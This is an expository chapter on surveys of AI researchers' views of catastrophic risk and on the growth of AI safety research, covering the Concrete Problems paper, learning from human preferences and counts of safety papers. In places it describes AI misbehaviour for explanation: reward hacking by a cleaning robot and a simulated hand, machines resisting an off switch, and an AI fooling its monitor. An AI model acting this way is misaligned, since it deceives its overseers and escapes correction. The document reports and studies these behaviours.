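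Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered. The survey asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, would exist at some point. Respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

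| Group | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The overall mean was 18 per cent, but this is a poor guide to mainstream opinion because two thirds of the answers came from the first two groups, philosophers, other theorists and AGI researchers whose conferences Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. The two groups of mainstream researchers averaged about 7 per cent. That figure comes from only 55 people, but it is the best available estimate of what such researchers thought before *Superintelligence* appeared. The most-cited authors gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 60 per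 cent.

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows had a higher response rate, with 80 of 193 answering. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. He did not ask whether it would be dangerous, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out.

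The two polls hardly conflict, although Etzioni used his results to argue against Bostrom. The median respondent among the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought there was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050. A fellow who agreed would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, the same answer as someone who expected to wait until 2500.

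### The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 responded. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the survey took about 12 minutes, and each person got a random selection of the questions. Respondents received a financial reward, and the invitation did not mention the survey's topic.

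Grace and her colleagues adapted Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run effects but defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent probability to an extremely good outcome, 25 per cent to a good one, 10 per cent to a bad one and 5 per cent to an extremely bad one (the survey's example was human extinction).

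Respondents were less dismissive of an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel had been in 2009. When they read a short version of the argument, 29 per cent thought it likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent thought the chances about even, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely.

The most useful answers for judging the early community's complaint concern Stuart Russell. Some respondents read an excerpt from his argument that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Grace and colleagues then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem:

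| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% |
| Yes, an important problem | 34% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

Seventy per cent of respondents thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important. But when Grace and her colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on this problem now, compared with other problems in the field, 63 per cent answered that it was less valuable or much less valuable. Only about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 per cent of them thought the problem was at least moderately important but less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field.

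This is the clearest evidence that, by 2016, researchers were more often postponing the problem than dismissing it. David Plaisted and Hector Levesque had similarly put it off when Alexander Kruel interviewed them, but a few interviews couldn't show how common this was. The wording may have slightly favored Russell's argument, since respondents read an excerpt from a leading textbook author and no reply to it, but that would not explain why so many of them wanted to leave the problem for later.

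### Why researchers disagreed with safety advocates

The 2016 survey also asked how much "people's concerns about future risks from AI" were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings were most important. Of the 118 people who answered the first part, 74 also wrote something for the second. Grace (2017) sorted their explanations in a blog post that September.

Most respondents thought that the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. Grace interpreted the three leading categories of explanation as a single view, that human-level AI must be extremely far away because nobody knows how to build a general AI. On this view, AI's famous successes make up a large part of what it can do, systems that perform well often fail when the task changes slightly, and existing methods need very well-specified problems.

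Grace was inclined to defer to the researchers about the state of AI, and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought. She was less sure that they had understood the disagreement. She had the impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, and so conclude that anyone who is worried must expect dangerous AI soon.

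She also admitted that the question was too broad. "People's concerns" could mean Russell's argument or a tabloid story about killer robots, and a respondent might have thought the first was sound and the second absurd. The same question got similar answers later. In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents said the concerns were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings, and in 2023, 55 per cent did.

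Researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive have not held up well. In 2016 their median forecast was that AI would take 43 years to routinely prove publishable mathematical theorems. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI systems solved problems of that kind in 2026. People who had put off thinking about the danger because AI was weak were relying on forecasts that, at least in mathematics, were decades too long.

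### Two series of answers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) reports both surveys. The 2022 survey went to half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in the previous year, and 738 people answered, or 17 per cent. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people answered, or 15 per cent. In 2023, researchers from the original two conferences held very similar views to the others, so the change in who received the survey probably did not affect the comparison between surveys much.

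The survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". It defined safety research as research mainly aimed at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities.

| Year | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share wanting safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 49% |
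| 2022 | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 5% | 70% |

Unlike the other series, the share of respondents who wanted more safety research changed, rising 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise is about four times the standard error for samples of that size, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The further rise of two points in 2023 could easily be chance. Nearly all of the measured change therefore came before ChatGPT, the 2023 open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Respondents were also judging against the level of safety work at the time, which was higher in 2022 than in 2016, so a researcher whose ideal amount had stayed the same should have become less likely to ask for more.

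The share of respondents who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important problems in the field also rose, from 39 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023. The share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 per cent. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

Researchers' estimates of the risk fell between 2022 and 2023, just as public warnings were getting louder, although the median stayed at 5 per cent. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median is less informative here because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and it stays at 5 per cent as long as the middle respondent gives that answer, however much the answers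 above and below it change.

A 2019 survey also suggests that the median is less steady than the table implies. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 of 2,652 took part. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. The median may have fallen to 2 per cent and then returned to 5 per cent, but I think differences between the surveys are a likelier explanation. These surveys show no sign of a steady rise.

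The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022, and was still 10 per cent in 2023. Researchers also brought their forecasts forward after ChatGPT. In 2022 they gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. Demand for safety research rose between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date moved by only a year, and barely rose in 2023, when the date moved by 13 years. This timing does not fit the idea that researchers were simply putting off their fears until AI came closer, because an earlier date would then make them want work to start sooner. The stable 5 per cent estimate of danger does fit that idea. The question told researchers to assume that the machines would exist, so an earlier date might not have changed their answer.

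AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. Its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon", and Grace said much the same in July 2025 in reply to a forum question about newer surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The results do not seem to have appeared since, so both series end in 2023.

### The researchers who did not answer

About four in five of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 did not answer. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a fraction r of the people invited to a survey answer it, and that a share s of those who answer hold some view. Those respondents make up r × s of everyone invited. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining 1 − r might also hold the view, so the true share among everyone invited lies between r × s and r × s + (1 − r).

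In the 2016 survey, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, a rate of 21.5 per cent. According to the original paper, 48 per cent of respondents wanted more safety research, which is about 10 per cent of everyone contacted. If nothing were known about the views of the 78.5 per cent who did not respond, the share of all those contacted who wanted more safety research could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 89 per cent, if all of them did.

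Neither input is quite certain, but the uncertainty barely changes the bounds. The rounded answers in the original paper's table add up to 47 per cent instead of 48, and the later journal article gives 49, but a one-point change in s moves the bounds by only a fifth of a point. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents, they used data on 406 respondents, not 352, which would make the bounds 12 and 87 per cent. Because only 167 people answered this question, s could also be off by several points, which would move each bound by about one point.

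A larger survey does not solve the problem of non-response. The 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many participants as the 2016 survey, but a lower response rate. If 15 per cent of the researchers invited responded, and 70 per cent of those respondents held a given view, the share of all invited researchers who held it could be anywhere from 11 to 95 per cent, a wider range than in 2016.

The true share is very unlikely to be near either end of the range. The lower bound would be correct only if every researcher who ignored the email was content with the current priority of safety research, even though half of those who answered were not. Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range by showing whether researchers' opinions were related to their decision to answer.

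A vague invitation and a payment should attract researchers who have no special interest in AI risk, since people can't decline a survey because of its subject if they don't know what the subject is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested a $50 reward on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and then offered it to everyone. Their emails gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. But the emails also linked to the earlier surveys, which had become well known, so a suspicious recipient could easily find out what the new one was likely to ask.

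Müller and Bostrom had revealed much more in their letter to the most-cited authors, which said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To learn more about people who hadn't responded, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and they did not expect high-level machine intelligence especially late. But three replies are little evidence about the other 25, and Müller and Bostrom compared only their dates, not their views on catastrophe. Following up with a random sample of non-respondents is probably the best way to learn about them, if most can be persuaded to reply.

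Public records also show that respondents to the 2016 survey had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and that non-respondents had about 65 per cent more citations on average. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, but they are too large to be due to chance. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were again less likely to take part, and so were people in industry.

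This matters only if senior researchers hold different opinions, and the 2023 answers suggest that they differ a little. Among all participants, 58 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48 per cent of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field. If every non-respondent had been a veteran of this kind and had answered as the surveyed veterans did, the overall share would have been about 49 per cent instead of 58. That is a far smaller correction than the bounds allow. But it assumes that veterans who ignored the survey think like those who answered it, and a researcher who ignored it because the subject seemed silly may have the same seniority as one who responded.

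Differences in interest in the subject are the most likely source of bias in the results. Only 10 per cent of participants in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed advocates cannot have made up most of the sample. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave somewhat higher estimates of the chance of human extinction, with a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. (Another table in the article shows a much larger difference, but it is hard to reconcile with the medians given elsewhere.) So even if the survey badly underrepresented people with little interest, the true median should not be much below 5 per cent, unless those who refused differ from the uninterested people who took part.

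### How the wording changes the answers

Respondents' forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, or close to it. In 2023 the first group gave an even chance by 2047 and the second by 2116. The forecasts also depended on whether respondents estimated years or probabilities. When they estimated the number of years until a 50 per cent chance, the combined answer was 17 years, but when they estimated the chance by fixed years, it worked out at 34.

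The probability of extinction is surely no easier to estimate than a date. Grace and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk to humanity from AI. Their answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of the odds of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that such examples wouldn't change their answers too.

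Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president who signed the 2015 open letter, criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions were framed from the perspective of people who already fear extinction from AI. For some questions, respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

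Dietterich was right that the assumption matters. Like the answers to Kruel's first question, these answers assume that such machines will exist, so anyone who doubts that would put the overall risk lower. Headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity omitted this condition and reported "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as extinction alone.

AI Impacts replied that people had misunderstood its method, and accepted some of the blame because it had described the 2022 survey so tersely. Its journal article offers a more substantial defence. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction, none of which told them to assume anything. One was simply how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. The median answer to each question was 5 or 10 per cent, so dropping the assumption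 did not lower the estimates.

The answers to the three questions also suggest that respondents were expressing a general level of worry more than calculating a probability. In 2023, 47 per cent put the chance of AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way at 10 per cent or more, while 51 per cent did so when asked about this happening because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the group asked the second question should still have given clearly lower answers.

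All of these questions mention extinction, so they cannot be used to answer the rest of Dietterich's objection. A team at University College London avoided this by asking researchers an open question about their worries. Only 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk.

That result and the median of 5 per cent can both be right, because someone may think there is a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster in the distant future and still worry more about what is happening this year. In the 2023 survey, some respondents rated how much concern each of eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh when the problems were ranked by how many people chose "extreme". Looking only at the extinction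 questions would give an exaggerated impression of how much the subject worried researchers.

The support for more safety research calls for similar caution. The question listed four examples of such research, and only one concerned long-term existential risks. The others were making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. In 2023 half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about bias, which made no difference to the results. The 70 per cent who wanted more safety research, like the signatories of the 2015 letter, therefore include people who had reasons other than existential risk.

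Question wording can also change whether a majority agrees. In a 2022 survey, 36 per cent of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 per cent of the more than 6,000 people invited had responded.

### Familiarity with the safety arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field checked what respondents knew as well as recording their opinions, which most surveys don't do. Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, mostly academic researchers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, but Field also invited doctoral students, some professional contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme.

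Field asked respondents how familiar they were with several terms, and 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (That figure is from the paper's table; the abstract reports even lower awareness.) Bostrom's argument that a machine would resist being switched off depends on this idea. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, but everyone was familiar with machine-learning algorithms. In 2022, Vael Gates had found that many researchers knew the word "alignment" but few knew the arguments behind it. This was apparently still true after two years of news coverage.

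The respondents' opinions were more favourable to the safety community than their knowledge would suggest. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Since 77 and 42 add up to 119, at least 19 per cent must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to worry about. They may have had other catastrophes in mind, or they may have agreed that researchers should be concerned without being very concerned themselves.

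Field found that the respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that explaining the concepts should come first. The link is real, but it does not show that learning about the arguments makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Safety researchers, who knew the terms and took the risk seriously, made up about one in eleven respondents and probably account for part of the link. Ernest Davis and Yann LeCun both understood the arguments well and were not persuaded.

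The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that ignorance of the argument was still common in the 2020s among people willing to give an opinion on it. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought they could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and many researchers who held this view had probably never encountered the standard reply.

### The gap in 2026

Newer surveys of experts report some high estimates of risk, but they do not extend either series. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's responses, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds covering 24 kinds of risk. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations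 and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

The study's definition of "catastrophe" includes events far smaller than extinction: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single hurricane can cause, or severe damage to things that have no price, such as democratic norms. An expert who expected a huge but recoverable financial crash could give a high estimate without fearing for humanity's survival. Saeri and colleagues also sought people who knew about the risks, and did not try to sample people who publish machine-learning papers. Their results are useful for comparing one risk with another, but the difference between their 21.5 per cent and the earlier 5 per cent does not show that fear has quadrupled.

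The surveys hint more strongly at a change in views about the speed of AI progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27 per cent preferred the current speed and 39 per cent preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two questions are not equivalent, because a researcher could be optimistic about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it. If anything, agreeing with the newer one seems to require a stronger view.

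Leaders of the AI safety movement still give much higher estimates of the risk than most researchers gave in the latest AI Impacts survey. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered a survey and let the organisers publish their answers. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related work. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Nine put it at 70 per cent or more.

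The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The question covered every cause of extinction, and at least one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war. Some thought that permanent disempowerment need not be a disaster if the future still reflected human values. More than two years of rapid progress also separate the two surveys. And the 59 had been invited to a meeting about existential risk, so they were likely to think it high. But the gap is too large for these reasons to explain fully. The lowest estimate among the 59 was 5 per cent, the median among AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

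## Safety in papers, textbooks and conferences

Many respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey thought that the problem Stuart Russell described could wait. Very few people published research on it before 2014, although the field's standard textbook had a passage on the danger. Safety later became an ordinary subject in machine learning, but many papers now counted as safety research have little to do with catastrophe.

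### Research before 2014

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni presented *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* at AAAI's annual conference. They imagined telling a software agent to free some disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files. They asked how to define "harm" precisely enough for a planning program to avoid it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed their paper, along with the 2015 open letter, as an earlier call for work on safety.

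Engineers who build physical machines had a longer tradition of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot enter a dangerous state. Amodei and colleagues admired an effort to verify the entire US aircraft collision avoidance system. But such proofs are often not feasible for systems that learn from data, so machine-learning researchers could use little of this work directly.

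Machine ethics was a small field of its own by 2005, when AAAI held a symposium on it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of later work, cites a paper from the symposium by Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen. They wrote programs that applied two ethical theories to a choice of actions. The programs gave advice but could not act on it.

The early safety community published a few technical papers too. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote a report on how to make a machine indifferent to a chosen event, so that the machine would not try to prevent it. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* appeared at the 2011 AGI conference, and Omohundro had presented his paper on the drives of AI systems at the 2008 one. Burden and colleagues describe the work of this period as largely theoretical.

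Mainstream conferences paid little attention even to related subjects. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for words such as "ethics", "privacy" and "society". At the leading AI and robotics conferences, they never found more than about 12 matches per thousand titles, and the rate did not rise substantially with the boom in neural networks after 2010. This is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, because their list left out "safety" and so would have missed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

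Amodei and colleagues had an innocent explanation for some of the neglect. A machine is much more likely to cause side effects in a complex environment, and it may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat its designers in a dangerous way. They thought this "may explain why these problems have received so little study in the past". A researcher building a spam filter in 2005 could not have observed these problems or run experiments on them.

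### The standard textbook

Generations of students learned AI from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Russell and Peter Norvig, which Prates and colleagues call the most cited book on the subject. In the second-to-last chapter of the 2009 edition, Russell and Norvig listed six risks, the last being that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. They explained that it is hard to give a machine the right objective, and that a machine that learns may develop behaviour nobody intended. They also discussed Good's intelligence explosion and cited Omohundro.

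They also summarised Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as arguing that designers should build friendliness in from the start, but expect their own designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They called this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Their opening chapter mentioned Friendly AI in one sentence.

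In the 2020 edition, Russell and Norvig moved the problem to the front of the book. In the first chapter, they described the usual approach to AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, and argued that it is inadequate for powerful machines because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. They called the task of matching the machine's objective to people's real preferences the "value alignment problem". They also worked through an example in which a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Most chapters still teach methods for pursuing a supplied objective.

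Lecturers who taught from the 2009 edition had a book that contained the argument, which counts against the claim that researchers could not have come across it. But few courses reach chapter 26, and few of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 knew the argument in detail. The change between editions also reflects the views of two authors, one of whom had by then campaigned on the subject for six years.

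### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Three years earlier, Amodei and Steinhardt had disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether mainstream researchers would ever take up the problem.

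"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed accidents, defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". It illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

If a cleaning robot's objective covers only cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Amodei and colleagues called this a negative side effect. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may disable its camera or cover the mess with something it cannot see through, which they called reward hacking. In both cases, the designer has specified the wrong objective.

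The problem of scalable oversight arises when the designer can recognise a good result but cannot check for it often. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a few answers.

Even a robot with a perfect objective can do damage because of what it hasn't learned yet. It should try different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, so the robot should notice when it is somewhere unfamiliar (robustness to distributional shift).

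Amodei and colleagues explained why some obvious ways to prevent side effects fail. A designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the office now and at the start, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The designer could also penalise the robot for having influence, using a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for one bit of information, the same as a light switch.

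None of these examples requires a superintelligent machine. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book, but thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The robot that hides the mess makes the same kind of error as Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, but a graduate student can build a simple version of the robot and measure whether a remedy works. The paper proposed experiments for each problem, which gave academics something like Steinhardt's "free paper".

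The five problems do not include the intelligence explosion, and the paper only briefly mentions the question of whether a machine would let people switch it off, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right". A reader could accept the whole paper and still think that AI would never threaten humanity, which probably helped the paper spread. Its authors thanked Norvig and Google's Jeff Dean, as well as Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jessica Taylor of MIRI.

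Critics have since criticised the paper for being too remote from the harm that AI already does. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. They argued that the technical definitions miss much of what goes wrong in practice, because failures also depend on the people and organisations around a system.

### Learning from human preferences

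A year later Christiano and Amodei, by then both at OpenAI, worked with Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind and two other researchers on the problem of giving a system the right objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they tried to train a system to do things that people can recognise but not easily specify.

In their method, the system acts in a simulated world, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score each moment of behaviour. The system then learns to behave in ways that score highly, the person compares clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

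The reward model turns scores into predictions about the person's choice. If the scores in the first clip add up to *a* and those in the second to *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). This is 50 per cent when the totals are equal, about 73 per cent when the first is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible.

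A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Writing a formula that rewards a good backflip would have been difficult. On several standard movement tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary training with a known objective. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method could also fail by rewarding what looked good. When OpenAI announced the work, it described a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

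OpenAI later applied the method to language models, asking people to compare written answers instead of clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way, and other companies used the approach to train their own chatbots. Developers have since used AI systems to make many of the comparisons.

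A technique that began as safety research thus helped make chatbots pleasant to use and worth paying for. Some people in the safety community complained that this had sped up commercial AI. Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had only a modest effect on the pace and that researchers needed to solve such basic problems first. The weakness seen in the simulated hand is closely related to the one he warned about in Toronto in 2026.

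### Workshops at the main conferences

Researchers often present new subjects at workshops, small meetings attached to a large conference, because it is easier to get a paper accepted there. At AAAI's January 2015 conference, a workshop on AI and ethics included work from both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's Nate Soares and colleagues analysed a machine with an off switch. Burden and colleagues explain that a machine that values being switched off too little will resist, while one that values it too much will try to make people press the switch. A machine that is exactly indifferent has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

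In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems* appeared, Steinhardt and others held an ICML workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a title that would not have put off a researcher who disliked talk of superintelligence. AAAI began a workshop specifically on AI safety in 2019.

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reports that workshops and panels on safety had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI by 2021. Safety still had no conference of its own, while the workshop on fairness had already grown into a full conference. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records that NeurIPS began requiring all authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work in 2020. These statements did not have to address catastrophic risk.

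Informal meetings also grew. Tamirisa and Bharathi reported in *ML Safety Social* that their evening gatherings at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300 people. This turnout was respectable but small compared with the many thousands who attend these conferences.

### Counting safety papers

The broadest count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a program to identify safety research among English-language articles on AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023. The annual number grew by 312 per cent over the period, but safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. In an earlier version of the data, reported by Semafor, safety's share between 2017 and 2021 was 5 per cent for American authors and 1 per cent for Chinese authors.

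ETO's newer data, covering 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. These are 21 per cent of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10 per cent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total. On these figures, safety's share would be just under 3 per cent. The rise from 2 per cent may not be real, because the inputs are rounded and ETO has improved its underlying data.

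Growth was faster at the main conferences. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019 were about the safety of advanced AI, or 0.3 per cent. The share was 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers, not including that year's NeurIPS). A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the line between safety and ordinary reliability research is fuzzy.

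Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. The number at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the share at the general conferences stayed at around 8 per cent because the conferences were growing so quickly. These figures differ from the previous set, but the two are compatible if safety's share of papers rose while the share of other topics in the category fell. Security and safety was the largest of the four topics that Stanford HAI tracks in 2025, with 641 papers.

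#### How the definition changes the answer

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives enough detail to compare several definitions on the same papers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and made one list of keywords for safety and another for ethics, including fairness. They used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, then labelled each paper by which list its keywords came from.

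| Papers that count as safety | Number | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Those matching only the safety list | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Those matching the safety list, with or without the ethics list | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Those matching either list | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Including work on fairness more than doubles the share. Someone asking whether researchers worked on catastrophic risk would not want to count a paper about loan decisions. There is a reasonable case for counting it as safety work, though, since a bank's program that discriminates against some applicants has failed to do what people wanted.

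Robustness research is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher publishes a way to stop a few stickers from making a driverless car misread a road sign. The paper counts as safety research under ETO's definition, which covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". Its obvious purpose is to prevent car crashes, but the same method might one day help protect a program that monitors a dangerous AI, because that AI could look for inputs that fool its monitor. Whether to count the paper as work on catastrophic risk depends on how much weight to give this possible use. ETO warns that its figures may describe the wrong research for readers mainly concerned with longer-term risk.

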